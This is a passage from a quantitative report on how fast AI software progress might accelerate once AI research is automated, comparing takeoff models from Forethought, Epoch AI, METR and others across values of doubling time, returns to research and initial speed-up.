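When r differs from 1, τ has some effect, because a faster past pace fits more doublings into the three years, over which progress can speed up or slow down. With r at 1.2, p at 0.3 and no ceiling, takeoff takes 4.3 months at the slow end of Ho's range and 3.5 at the fast end, so the 5.6-fold range in τ produces a difference of about 25%. If r is 0.8, the direction reverses, and takeoff takes 4.7 months at the slow end and 7.0 at the fast end. A higher estimate of past software progress then implies a slower takeoff, because there are more doublings to cover and each takes longer than the last.

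Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of past AI progress into one, and a 20% chance for at least ten years. These are years of total AI progress, half of which it attributes to software and half to additional computation. Three years of AI progress therefore means six years of software progress, or 24 doublings if τ is 3 months. At r = 1 and f = 8, those six years of software progress would take 9 months, whether τ were 1, 3 or 10 months. This is probably why fixing τ did little harm to the paper's main results. It also means that those results aren't evidence that τ is unimportant for takeoff in general.

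Even this cancellation relies on software having supplied exactly half of past progress. We know more about how fast physical computation has grown than about how fast software has improved, so it makes more sense to hold computation's contribution fixed while τ varies. Forethought's 6-month doubling time for training efficiency means two doublings a year, so its equal split implies two more from computation. Three years of AI progress then include six doublings from computation, which software also has to supply in the model's scenario.

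At r = 1 and f = 8, the three years of AI progress now take 13.5 months if training efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, 9 months if every 6, and 6.1 months if every 2.1. The longest time is 2.2 times the shortest, which falls between exact proportionality and no effect. This reading of "years of AI progress" seems the fairest when software is the uncertain part.

### Which endpoint to use

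Whether to measure the distance in doublings or in years should depend on how the modeller estimated it. In comparing its model with AI 2027, Forethought estimates the distance from full automation to a superintelligent AI researcher, one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher at an AI company. It puts this distance at a 100-million-fold improvement in rank among researchers. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, it converts this into a million-fold increase in effective compute, and then into six years of progress at 10× a year.

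If the 10× figure is wrong, the million-fold gap stays the same and only the number of years changes, so an estimate like this should hold the number of doublings fixed. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings of training efficiency, or 40 doublings of the number of AI workers. With Forethought's central values and no ceiling, 40 doublings take 8.3 months at its assumed pace, and between 2.9 and 16.5 months across Ho's range. Because later doublings are quicker, 40 doublings take only 50% longer than 20.

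Other estimates start from observed progress. It took three years to get from GPT-3.5 to o3, and a modeller might judge that superintelligence is two more jumps of that size away. Years are the right unit for this judgement, because new evidence about τ would change the estimated number of doublings in each jump but not the three years that the observed jump took.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use this second approach, since they state each gap between milestones in years of human work on software alone. They then adjust for a multiplier, which is how much AI systems speed up the research. If a gap would take humans five years and the multiplier were 25, crossing it would take 2.4 months. Their calculation doesn't need τ, but someone who revised their view of past software progress might also want to revise the five years.

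Open Philanthropy's model and GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, take the first approach. According to the AI Futures Project, both specify how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. METR's model likewise requires software to grow by a fixed factor for automation to rise from 50% to 73% of AI research tasks. Physical computation also grows in these models and provides part of the required increase, so a longer τ delays the endpoint by less than the formula for T implies.

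| Published result | How it states the distance | Effect of a longer τ on the projected time |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Enough doublings for a tenfold faster pace | Rises in proportion |
| Li and colleagues | Infinitely many doublings | Rises in proportion |
| Open Philanthropy, GATE | Fixed increase in effective compute | Rises, but less than in proportion |
| METR | Fixed growth factor between levels of automation | Rises, but less than in proportion |
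| Forethought | Years of past AI progress | None at r = 1; otherwise depends on r |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Years of work by human researchers | None, unless the estimated years change |

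## How much does takeoff time change if only the returns to research change?

Raising the returns to research, r, leaves the first doubling unchanged but shortens each later one relative to the one before it, so the effect compounds. A shorter doubling time, τ, shortens every step of takeoff by the same proportion. The time needed for 20 doublings varies about 200-fold across Forethought's range for r (0.4 to 3.6), compared with 5.6-fold across Ho's range for τ. Nearly all of the 200-fold variation comes from values of r below 1.

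### The threshold at r = 1

Progress accelerates in Forethought's model only if r is above 1, because each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

The threshold is 1 because each doubling of the total research ever done on AI software takes twice as much work as the last. Each doubling also makes the AI workforce 2^r times as large, so the workforce keeps up only if r is at least 1. At r = 0.4 it grows only 1.3-fold and progress slows, while at r = 3.6 it grows 12-fold and progress speeds up.

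*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to research, r, at 1.07. This means that doubling total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

### Takeoff time across the published range

The table applies Forethought's rule with p = 0.3 and no ceiling on software. S is the total length of all the doublings divided by the length of the first. The last column assumes Forethought's past doubling time of 3 months and an initial speed-up of 8. Forethought doesn't publish these results.

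| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | S for 10 doublings | S for 20 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 137% | 59 | 1,396 | 44 years |
| 0.6 | 115% | 20 | 101 | 38 months |
| 0.8 | 105% | 12.8 | 34 | 12.8 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 | 20 | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 97% | 8.6 | 14.7 | 5.5 months |
| 2.0 | 90% | 6.5 | 8.9 | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 86% | 5.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 months |

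Across the range of returns to research, the longest takeoff time is about 11 times the shortest if takeoff takes 10 doublings, and about 200 times if it takes 20. The effect of returns therefore depends heavily on the distance to superintelligence, whereas the effect of τ is 5.6-fold in both cases.

At r = 0.4 the twentieth doubling alone takes almost 12 years. The supply of chips is unlikely to stay constant for that long, so the 44 years is not a forecast. This figure means that software progress alone would not produce a takeoff, and the outcome would depend on how quickly developers added computation.

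Values of r only slightly below 1 lengthen takeoff much less than lower values do. At r = 0.8, takeoff takes a little over a year, about 70% longer than at r = 1. A modeller who knows only that r is below 1 therefore can't tell whether to expect a delay of months or of decades.

### Why high returns save so little time

Raising r from 1 to 3.6 shortens takeoff by a factor of 1.8 for 10 doublings and 2.9 for 20, both smaller than the 5.6-fold effect of τ. The early doublings take most of the time, and they happen before progress has accelerated much. At r = 3.6, the first five doublings take more than half the time that infinitely many would.

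Even infinitely high returns wouldn't shorten takeoff much more. As r rises without limit, the exponent in the update rule approaches −p, so with p at 0.3 each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. Twenty doublings then take 5.2 times as long as the first, compared with 6.8 times at r = 3.6. Raising r from 1 can therefore shorten 20 doublings by at most a factor of 3.8.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early example of such a series, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In his example, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Shortening the later doublings further can save at most two of those years, because the first doubling takes the other two.

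Ord's main argument suggests that high returns matter even less. Each pass around the feedback loop, in which AI systems find an improvement and developers put it into use, takes a minimum amount of time. Like Li and colleagues, Ord finds that a fixed delay stops software from reaching infinity in finite time. Software could do so only if the length of a pass, which Ord calls the generation time, shrank towards zero fast enough, and Ord thinks this is very unlikely.

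A minimum time per pass would matter well before growth became infinite. At r = 3.6 and Forethought's pace, the twentieth doubling takes about 16 hours. If each pass instead produces one doubling and takes at least a week, twenty doublings take 4.9 months at r = 3.6, not 2.6, and still take 7.5 months at r = 1. Raising r from 1 to 3.6 then speeds up the twenty doublings 1.5-fold instead of 2.9-fold. This result depends on the assumption of one doubling per pass. Ord points out that software could improve by more and more in each generation, in which case growth could be extremely fast even with a fixed generation time.

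Near Forethought's central value, small changes in r matter about as much as small changes in τ. Raising r by 10%, from 1.2 to 1.32, shortens the time for 20 doublings by 12%, while cutting τ by 10% shortens it by 10%. The benefit of raising r fades only at higher values.

High returns also save more time when superintelligence is further away. At r = 1, S rises in proportion to the number of doublings, but at r = 3.6 it levels off at about 7. Forethought puts a superintelligent AI researcher roughly 40 doublings away when it counts AI workers. Over that distance, raising r from 1 to 3.6 cuts the time 5.6-fold, as much as going from the longest τ in the range to the shortest. At r = 0.4, the 40 doublings would take more than 20,000 years.

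### What p changes

The returns to parallel work, p, determine how strongly r affects the pace. Forethought's range for p is 0.15 to 0.6. Instantly doubling the number of parallel researchers speeds up progress by 11% at the low end and 52% at the high end. These are the values of S for 20 doublings, again with no ceiling:

| r | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 128 | 1,396 | about 303,000 |
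| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 17.0 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| 3.6 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

At r = 1, p has no effect on takeoff time. Changing p changes takeoff time by a factor of 1.5 at Forethought's central r, but by a factor of more than 2,000 at r = 0.4. A high p makes takeoff faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. Although a higher p makes parallel researchers more productive, it can slow takeoff here because r is held constant. Since r is p/β, a higher p with the same r implies a higher β, which means improvements get harder to find more quickly.

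The calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how much p can matter at a given r. Their exponents give an r of about 1.4, not far above Forethought's central value. Their p equals λ, or 1.40, because they leave out the computation used for experiments. With the same r and a p of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last instead of 76%. The tenfold rise in pace would then take 40 doublings and about six years instead of nine doublings and 17 months.

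Their λ of 1.40 looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both describe λ as at most 1.

The asymmetry around r = 1 also depends partly on holding p constant. A modeller could instead hold β at Forethought's central value of 0.25 and let p rise and fall with r. Twenty doublings would then take 64 times as long as the first doubling at r = 0.4, and 2.8 times as long at r = 3.6. Most of the sensitivity would lie above r = 1. The 2.8 figure requires a p of 0.9, which is well outside Forethought's range.

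Forethought has good reason to draw r and p separately, because the evidence bears more directly on r than on β. But someone who thinks r is high because parallel research works well, rather than because ideas are easy to find, should expect a faster takeoff than the first table suggests.

### What the threshold takes for granted

In Forethought's formula, research labour and computation are moderately good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. With computation fixed, 1,000 times as much labour produces about 32 times as much research effort, and adding more labour always increases it.

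According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the condition for an explosion becomes much harder to meet if the elasticity is below 1, because adding labour can then raise research effort only up to a limit. Suppose labour and computation start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling labour raises research effort by a third, but multiplying labour by 1,000 doesn't quite double it. Software could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as it advanced (a negative β). The paper argues that this is fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

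In that case, an r above 1 at full automation wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration. Progress might speed up for a few doublings until a shortage of computing power for experiments made further labour nearly useless. The table of S values would be too optimistic for every r above 1.

Tadepalli adds a condition for the period before full automation. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always require humans, and the share of these tasks has to shrink quickly enough that they don't hold up the rest. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and this kind of capability growth both have returns above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, much higher than the 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Models that begin at full automation need only the efficiency condition, because they assume AI systems can already do every task.

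### A ceiling on software

As Chan and colleagues note, r must eventually fall below 1, because computational and physical limits will stop AI from improving. How soon that happens in Forethought's model depends on the initial value of r and how far away the limits are.

Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 36 doublings away. Each doubling then lowers r by about 0.03, so r falls to 1 after six doublings. Doublings get shorter until one takes 88% as long as the first, then get longer, and the twentieth takes almost twice as long as the first. For 20 doublings, the decline in r raises S from 14.7 to 21.7, which lengthens takeoff from 5.5 months to 8.1. For 10 doublings, S rises only from 8.6 to 9.2, because software is still far from its limits.

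The same ceiling makes little difference to the time if r starts at 3.6, because r then stays above 1 for 26 doublings. S for 20 doublings rises from 6.8 to 7.2. However, the ceiling lowers the speed of progress at the twentieth doubling from 17 times the initial pace to 11 times. At r = 0.4, the ceiling increases the time from 44 years to about 1,000, but this makes no practical difference.

The assumption that r declines steadily also affects the result. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, 20 doublings would take 5.5 months. If r dropped to 0.6 after five doublings, perhaps because many of the remaining improvements required enormous experiments, the 20 doublings would take about 17 months.

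### How far away the ceiling is

Forethought estimates that the ceiling on training efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the software that first fully automates AI research.

Forethought starts by comparing AI training with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 operations. Forethought supposes that a developer trains the first AI able to automate research with 10^28 operations, which makes the AI four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person. It then widens this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

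Forethought then listed ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans. The largest is more data. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. If the rules for training language models applied to brains, that would be far too little data for a network of that size, and correcting the imbalance might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. People also spend much of their time learning things unrelated to AI research, which accounts for another factor of at least 3 to 10. Other items, such as better teaching material and a better learning algorithm, rest on guesses by people Forethought interviewed. The low guesses multiply to 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude to avoid counting some gains twice.

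Forethought guessed that a better learning algorithm would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times. One critic objected that the evidence doesn't justify so narrow a range, and asked why the gain couldn't be 300 times or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain the size of the gain. The critic also worried that readers would mistake a formal model and its simulation for evidence about where the ceiling is.

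Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, largely accepted the first point. He agreed that the guess about learning algorithms was especially poorly grounded, and said it was fair to argue for a much wider range that gave more weight to very dramatic takeoffs. He denied that this was a flaw in the model, since anyone can enter a different range. He also maintained that the paper offers some evidence about the ceiling, because ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of most technologies, and because the interviews identified several big improvements beyond the brain when they might have identified none.

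Past gains are only weak evidence of how high the ceiling is. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. But Davidson conceded that this measures how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old capability, while the ceiling concerns how much more capability they can get from the same computation. Another reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

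The critic is right that the range is too narrow, but a higher ceiling would hardly change the time to a nearby endpoint. Forethought counts four doublings for each year of AI progress, which turns 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 24 to 64 doublings. With r starting at 1.2, 20 doublings take 15.5 months if the ceiling is 24 doublings away, 6.5 months if it is 64 away, and still 5.5 months if there is no ceiling. A higher ceiling mainly affects how far software goes after that. When Davidson reran the simulation with a higher upper limit, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed.

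An error at the low end would matter more. Forethought puts the distance from full automation to a superintelligent AI researcher at about six orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is also only six orders of magnitude away, software reaches that level just as r falls to zero, and the last few doublings take most of the time.

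## Can the two be varied independently?

Estimates of τ and r are linked, although this report has so far varied them one at a time. Researchers usually estimate r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A faster measured rate of software progress therefore shortens τ and raises r, and both changes shorten takeoff. If r changes in proportion to the measured rate, halving that rate makes 20 doublings take about 14 times as long, compared with twice as long if only τ changes.

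### Where r comes from

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive the simplest estimate of r from the growth law for ideas. In that law, the growth rate of software is proportional to E^λ × A^(−β), where E is research effort and A is the level of software. If software grows at a steady rate, the effects of rising E and rising A must cancel, so

λ × g_E = β × g_A

r = λ / β = g_A / g_E = τ_E / τ

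Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_E is the growth rate of research effort, and τ_E is the doubling time of research effort. If effort doubles every 12 months and software efficiency every 8, r is 12/8 = 1.5.

Steady growth constrains r, the ratio of λ to β, but barely constrains either one separately. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues estimate medians of 1.41 for λ and 0.985 for β, almost the same as the exponents Chan and colleagues use. The 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0, a 20-fold range, while the interval for r covers only a threefold range.

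The simple ratio can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Erdil and colleagues have unusually good data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model that uses the fluctuations in both series gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

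Even with better statistics, the estimate of r depends on the measured rate. Erdil and colleagues convert chess ratings into efficiency with a formula that equates about 99 rating points with a doubling of computing speed. If a doubling equaled half as many points, measured efficiency would have grown twice as fast at every date, and the same model would fit the data with the same λ and half the β. The estimate of r would rise from 0.83, which is below the threshold for acceleration, to about 1.65, which is well above it.

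### Published estimates

Erdil and colleagues also estimate r for four other kinds of software. For each, they have only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they measure research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. They combine these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. The table's doubling times for research effort are calculated from their simple ratios.

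| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Research effort doubles every | r, simple ratio | r, fitted (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

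Fast progress doesn't by itself mean high returns. Logic solvers improved much more slowly than image recognition, but they have the highest r in the table because so few extra researchers worked on them. The efficiency figure for logic solvers is also the least secure, because Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a paper's conclusion that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

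Forethought's March 2025 paper relies heavily on these results and adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Forethought warns that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable. For AI software, its best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, which it lowers to about 0.5 to 2 for a period of constant hardware.

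Researchers disagree about which field's estimate of r to start from. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, where the data are best and r is probably below 1. Forethought prefers image recognition, which it considers more relevant to advanced AI. Neither field provides a direct estimate for language models, although Forethought reports that a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI put r for language models at least as high as for image recognition.

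### From 1.4 to 1.2

The central value of 1.2 used in the earlier calculations comes from Forethought's August 2025 paper, which starts from the image-recognition estimate and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Same adjustment made to τ? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 | – |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Yes |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 | Yes |
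| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 | No |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 | No |
| Software has moved closer to its limits | 1.2 | No |

Converting training efficiency to AI workers raises the figure to 2.8. Forethought then multiplies it by 1.45 to account for post-training, because fine-tuning, prompting and tools can make a model more capable or let it think faster. It keeps this increase modest because such methods may soon stop yielding gains on any one underlying model.

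Forethought arrives at a doubling time (τ) of 3 months by making nearly the same two adjustments to it as to r. In total, the adjustments raise r 2.9-fold and cut τ about 2.8-fold, so anyone who doubts one of them has to change both inputs.

The assumed rate of conversion to AI workers can change takeoff time by about a factor of two. Forethought uses a rate of 2, but its evidence ranges from 1.7 to 2.5. If superintelligence is ten doublings of training efficiency away, then at the lower rate r is 1.02, τ is 3.5 months and takeoff takes 7.3 months. At the higher rate, r is 1.5, τ is 2.4 months and takeoff takes 3.7 months. Takeoff is faster at the higher rate, even though the endpoint has been converted too, because each improvement in software adds more research labour.

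The reduction from 4 to 3 accounts for a fixed supply of computation. Historically, researchers could run more experiments of a given size every year, and some of the progress credited to them came from those extra experiments. Forethought keeps the reduction small because the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of computation, so researchers can't run many more of these experiments than before.

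The last reduction applies the model's steady decline in r to the years before full automation and assumes that software starts about 10 orders of magnitude from its limits. If software improves by one order of magnitude every two years, it improves by three by 2030, and r falls from 1.7 to 1.2. A variant of the model that starts before full automation puts the limits 14 orders of magnitude away, which would leave r at 1.3.

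If Forethought had started from Stockfish's 0.83 and made the same proportional adjustments, it would have ended at 0.7.

### Nine months or sixteen

The largest of the three reductions, from 3 to 1.7, comes from comparing two studies of image recognition. As hardware grew, researchers could invent methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. In a takeoff with fixed hardware, that source of improvements would disappear.

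Forethought estimates the loss by comparing Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time of 9 months with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Hernandez and Brown used a fixed accuracy target, so their figure should exclude methods that help only at larger scales. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16.

One of Forethought's adjustments amounts to replacing one study's 9-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency with another study's 16-month figure. The number of researchers doubled about every 13 months, so r is 13/9, or 1.4, with the first figure and 13/16, or 0.8, with the second. Had Forethought started from the 16-month figure, its raw estimate would have been below 1, and the remaining adjustments would still have brought it to 1.2. The 9-month figure therefore cancels out, and the final estimate depends on the 16-month figure, which measures how quickly developers reduced the computation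 needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network.

The gap between the two studies' estimates may have little to do with hardware. The 16-month estimate is well inside the 95% interval around the 9-month estimate. The studies also cover different periods and use different methods. Developers had little reason to keep reducing the compute needed to reach a level of accuracy that soon became ordinary, so the 16-month estimate could be too slow.

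Forethought applies the 9/16 adjustment to r but leaves τ at 3 months. If a fixed scale of hardware makes improvements harder to find, it should arguably slow the starting pace as well, unless the initial speed-up already allows for this. Lengthening τ in the same proportion, to 5.3 months, makes 20 doublings take 9.8 months instead of 5.5. Dropping the adjustment raises r to 2.1 and shortens the time to 3.2 months. The projected time therefore varies threefold depending on how a modeller uses the adjustment, which is based on two old measurements of image recognition.

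### Changing both at once

Suppose a modeller revises only the measured rate of software progress in the estimate of r. If τ halves, the growth rate, g_A, doubles, and so does r. The returns to parallel work, p, stay at 0.3 because re-measuring past efficiency changes β but not λ, as in the chess example.

The next table starts from Forethought's central case, in which training efficiency grows 4× a year and r is 1.2. It covers 20 doublings in the number of AI workers, with an initial speed-up of 8 and no ceiling. Forethought doesn't publish these results.

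| Yearly growth in training efficiency | r in proportion to growth | Months if only τ changes | Months if τ and r change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 11 | 76 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| 4× | 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 6× | 1.55 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 16× | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Growth of 2× a year is one doubling a year, half the central rate, and it makes takeoff 13.7 times as long. The longer τ accounts for a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 6.9 comes from r, which is now low enough that each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Growth of 16× a year, double the central rate, divides the length of takeoff by 3.7.

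Over 10 doublings, r has less time to take effect. Halving the rate lengthens takeoff 4.7-fold, and doubling it shortens takeoff 2.8-fold.

The projected time for 20 doublings varies about 80-fold across Ho's whole range, from 2× to 50× a year, compared with 5.6-fold when r stays at 1.2. Most of the extra variation is at the slow end. With these inputs, r reaches 1 at growth of about 3.2× a year, so progress slows down at one common estimate, 3×, and speeds up at another, 4×.

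The connection between τ and r also matters when the distance to superintelligence is measured in years of past progress. In the central case, AI researchers would take 3.7 months to make as much software progress as was made in three years at the old pace. If only τ changes, halving the past rate gives 4.1 months and doubling it gives 3.1. If r changes too, the times are 6.5 and 1.6 months. Measuring the distance in years mostly removes the direct effect of τ, but not its effect through r.

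Ho makes a similar argument in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Some analyses of a software intelligence explosion assumed that efficiency had grown 3× a year, and Ho now thinks the rate is about 10×, which makes acceleration more likely. He expects the correction to raise r several-fold. With growth in research effort unchanged, the formula gives a smaller increase. Because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, it rises by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

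### When the connection weakens

r doesn't have to come from the same data as τ. Forethought takes its past doubling time from language models and its r from image recognition, so a new measurement of language-model progress changes τ but doesn't automatically enter its estimate of r. That makes the two inputs separate in the arithmetic. It doesn't make them independent, because the modeller is using image recognition as a stand-in for the returns to research on modern AI. Evidence that language models improved faster than anyone thought, with no more researchers, would be a reason to abandon the stand-in.

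The effect on r also depends on why the measured rate changed. If better data show that efficiency grew 10× a year rather than 3× over the same period, the same researchers achieved more than previously thought, and r should rise. But Ho acknowledges that progress may instead have sped up recently, perhaps because of post-training. If research effort began to grow faster at the same time, r could be unchanged while τ fell. Combining the new rate of progress with the old growth in effort would then overestimate r.

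Research effort is hard to measure, and here its definition is also unclear. As Erdil and colleagues point out, a modeller studying chess programs could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Researchers may also join a field because it is advancing quickly. In that case, faster progress comes with faster growth in effort, and the ratio between them changes less than either.

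Uncertainty about research effort weakens the link between software progress and r but doesn't remove it. If a modeller draws g_A and g_E at random and calculates r from them, some runs with fast software progress will still have a low r because effort also grew quickly. Ho's range for software progress alone would give r values from 0.6 to 3.4, nearly as wide as Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6. Adding realistic uncertainty about research effort and the five adjustments would make the range wider than Forethought's.

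Computation also complicates the estimate because it is another input to research. In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use annual growth rates from AI companies of 1.3 for computation, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software (about 3× a year). They give computation two-thirds of the weight in research effort, so total effort grows at 1.15 a year and r is 0.96. If computation is fixed, only labour can grow, and r falls to 0.32 because labour has a third of the weight.

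Their result is much lower than Forethought's, but it still depends on the rate of software progress. Raising that rate to 10× a year increases r from 0.32 to 0.67. If each doubling of training efficiency is also worth two doublings of the AI workforce, these values become 0.64 and 1.33, and r passes 1 when software progress reaches about 5.6× a year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how well research labour can replace computation, using a separate data set covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

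Some measured gains may not be due to researchers. Ho thinks much of the progress came from better data, and cites the large sums that AI companies pay for it; one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion. A count of researchers or published authors misses most of that work. If spending on data grew faster than the number of researchers, the usual method underestimates the growth in effort and overestimates r. Counting the work that went into the data as research effort would correct for this. Ignoring the gains from data would be wrong, because automated researchers could presumably produce data too.

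Larger training runs may account for another part of the gain, since some methods save proportionally more computation at larger scales. Ho argues that existing models count this part as a result of research and therefore overestimate r, perhaps drastically. Weighing this against the faster rate of progress, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before. A modeller who accepts his argument should exclude the same gains when estimating τ, because they would stop once computation stopped growing. The measured rate would then be a poor guide to both τ and r, but their corrected values would still move together.

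Forethought's adjustment for approaching limits weakens the connection between r and the measured rate of past progress. If full automation arrives in 2030 regardless of that rate, software that improves twice as fast uses up six of the 10 orders of magnitude of possible improvement by then instead of three, so r doubles to 3.4 before the adjustment and falls to 1.4 after it. At half the rate, r is 0.7 after the adjustment. Over 20 doublings, halving the measured rate then lengthens takeoff 6.4-fold and doubling it shortens takeoff 2.4-fold, compared with 13.7-fold and 3.7-fold if r were fully proportional to the rate. If full automation instead requires a particular level of software, developers use up the same amount of possible improvement at any speed, and the larger figures apply.

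## What pace of software progress would hold once AI research is automated?

Forethought's model sets the starting pace by dividing the past doubling time, τ, by the initial speed-up, f, so even a perfect measurement of past progress would leave the starting pace unknown. Forethought's range for f is 2 to 32, a 16-fold spread, while Ho's doubling times have a 5.6-fold spread. In the earlier worked example (20 doublings, r = 1.2, τ = 3 months), takeoff lasts 22 months if f is 2, 5.5 months if it is 8 and 1.4 months if it is 32.

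### How Forethought arrived at 8

Forethought collected several estimates of how much faster software would improve if each human researcher were replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of five researchers, asked for the total | 10× |
| Same survey, asked about each source of speed-up | 28× |
| AI 2027's interviews about working with less computation | 21× |
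| AI 2027's analysis of specific gains | 5× for a superhuman coder, 417× for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Simple production function | 15× |

When asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would go, the five researchers gave answers from 2× to 20×, with a geometric mean of 5×. Forethought doubled this to 10× because it attributes only half of AI progress to software. The researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. They gave much higher figures when they considered each source of speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running experiments at small scale.

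Researchers interviewed by the AI 2027 team expected to progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their usual computation. This matters because a huge AI workforce would have to share the chips that a few hundred people use now. But a 900-fold increase in labour would leave each unit of labour with a 900th of its previous computation, so the 21× estimate extrapolates far beyond the tenfold cut that the researchers considered.

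Forethought uses the same production function here as for the rest of takeoff. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8. Together they multiply it by 15. If a company used the whole 900-fold increase to run more copies at human speed, the pace would rise by a factor of 900^0.3, or 7.7, so f depends partly on how the company divides the increase between speed and number of copies.

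Forethought's median of 8 is lower than most of these estimates. Forethought chose a conservative figure because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. The estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28 have a geometric mean of about 17. Using 17 instead of 8 would shorten takeoff in the worked example from 5.5 months to 2.6, about as much as halving τ would.

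A more demanding definition of full automation would raise f, but it would also delay the start of takeoff.

### AI's help is already in recent measurements

Forethought's f is relative to the pace of 2020–2024, so applying it to a more recent doubling time can count AI's help twice. If AI had already sped up software progress by a factor of u when τ was measured, the corrected time for the first doubling after full automation is τ × u / f.

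The best evidence on u comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined the company's records, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

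The public part of the evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

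Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a takeoff modeller would want. Outsiders have to infer algorithmic progress from the overall speed-up.

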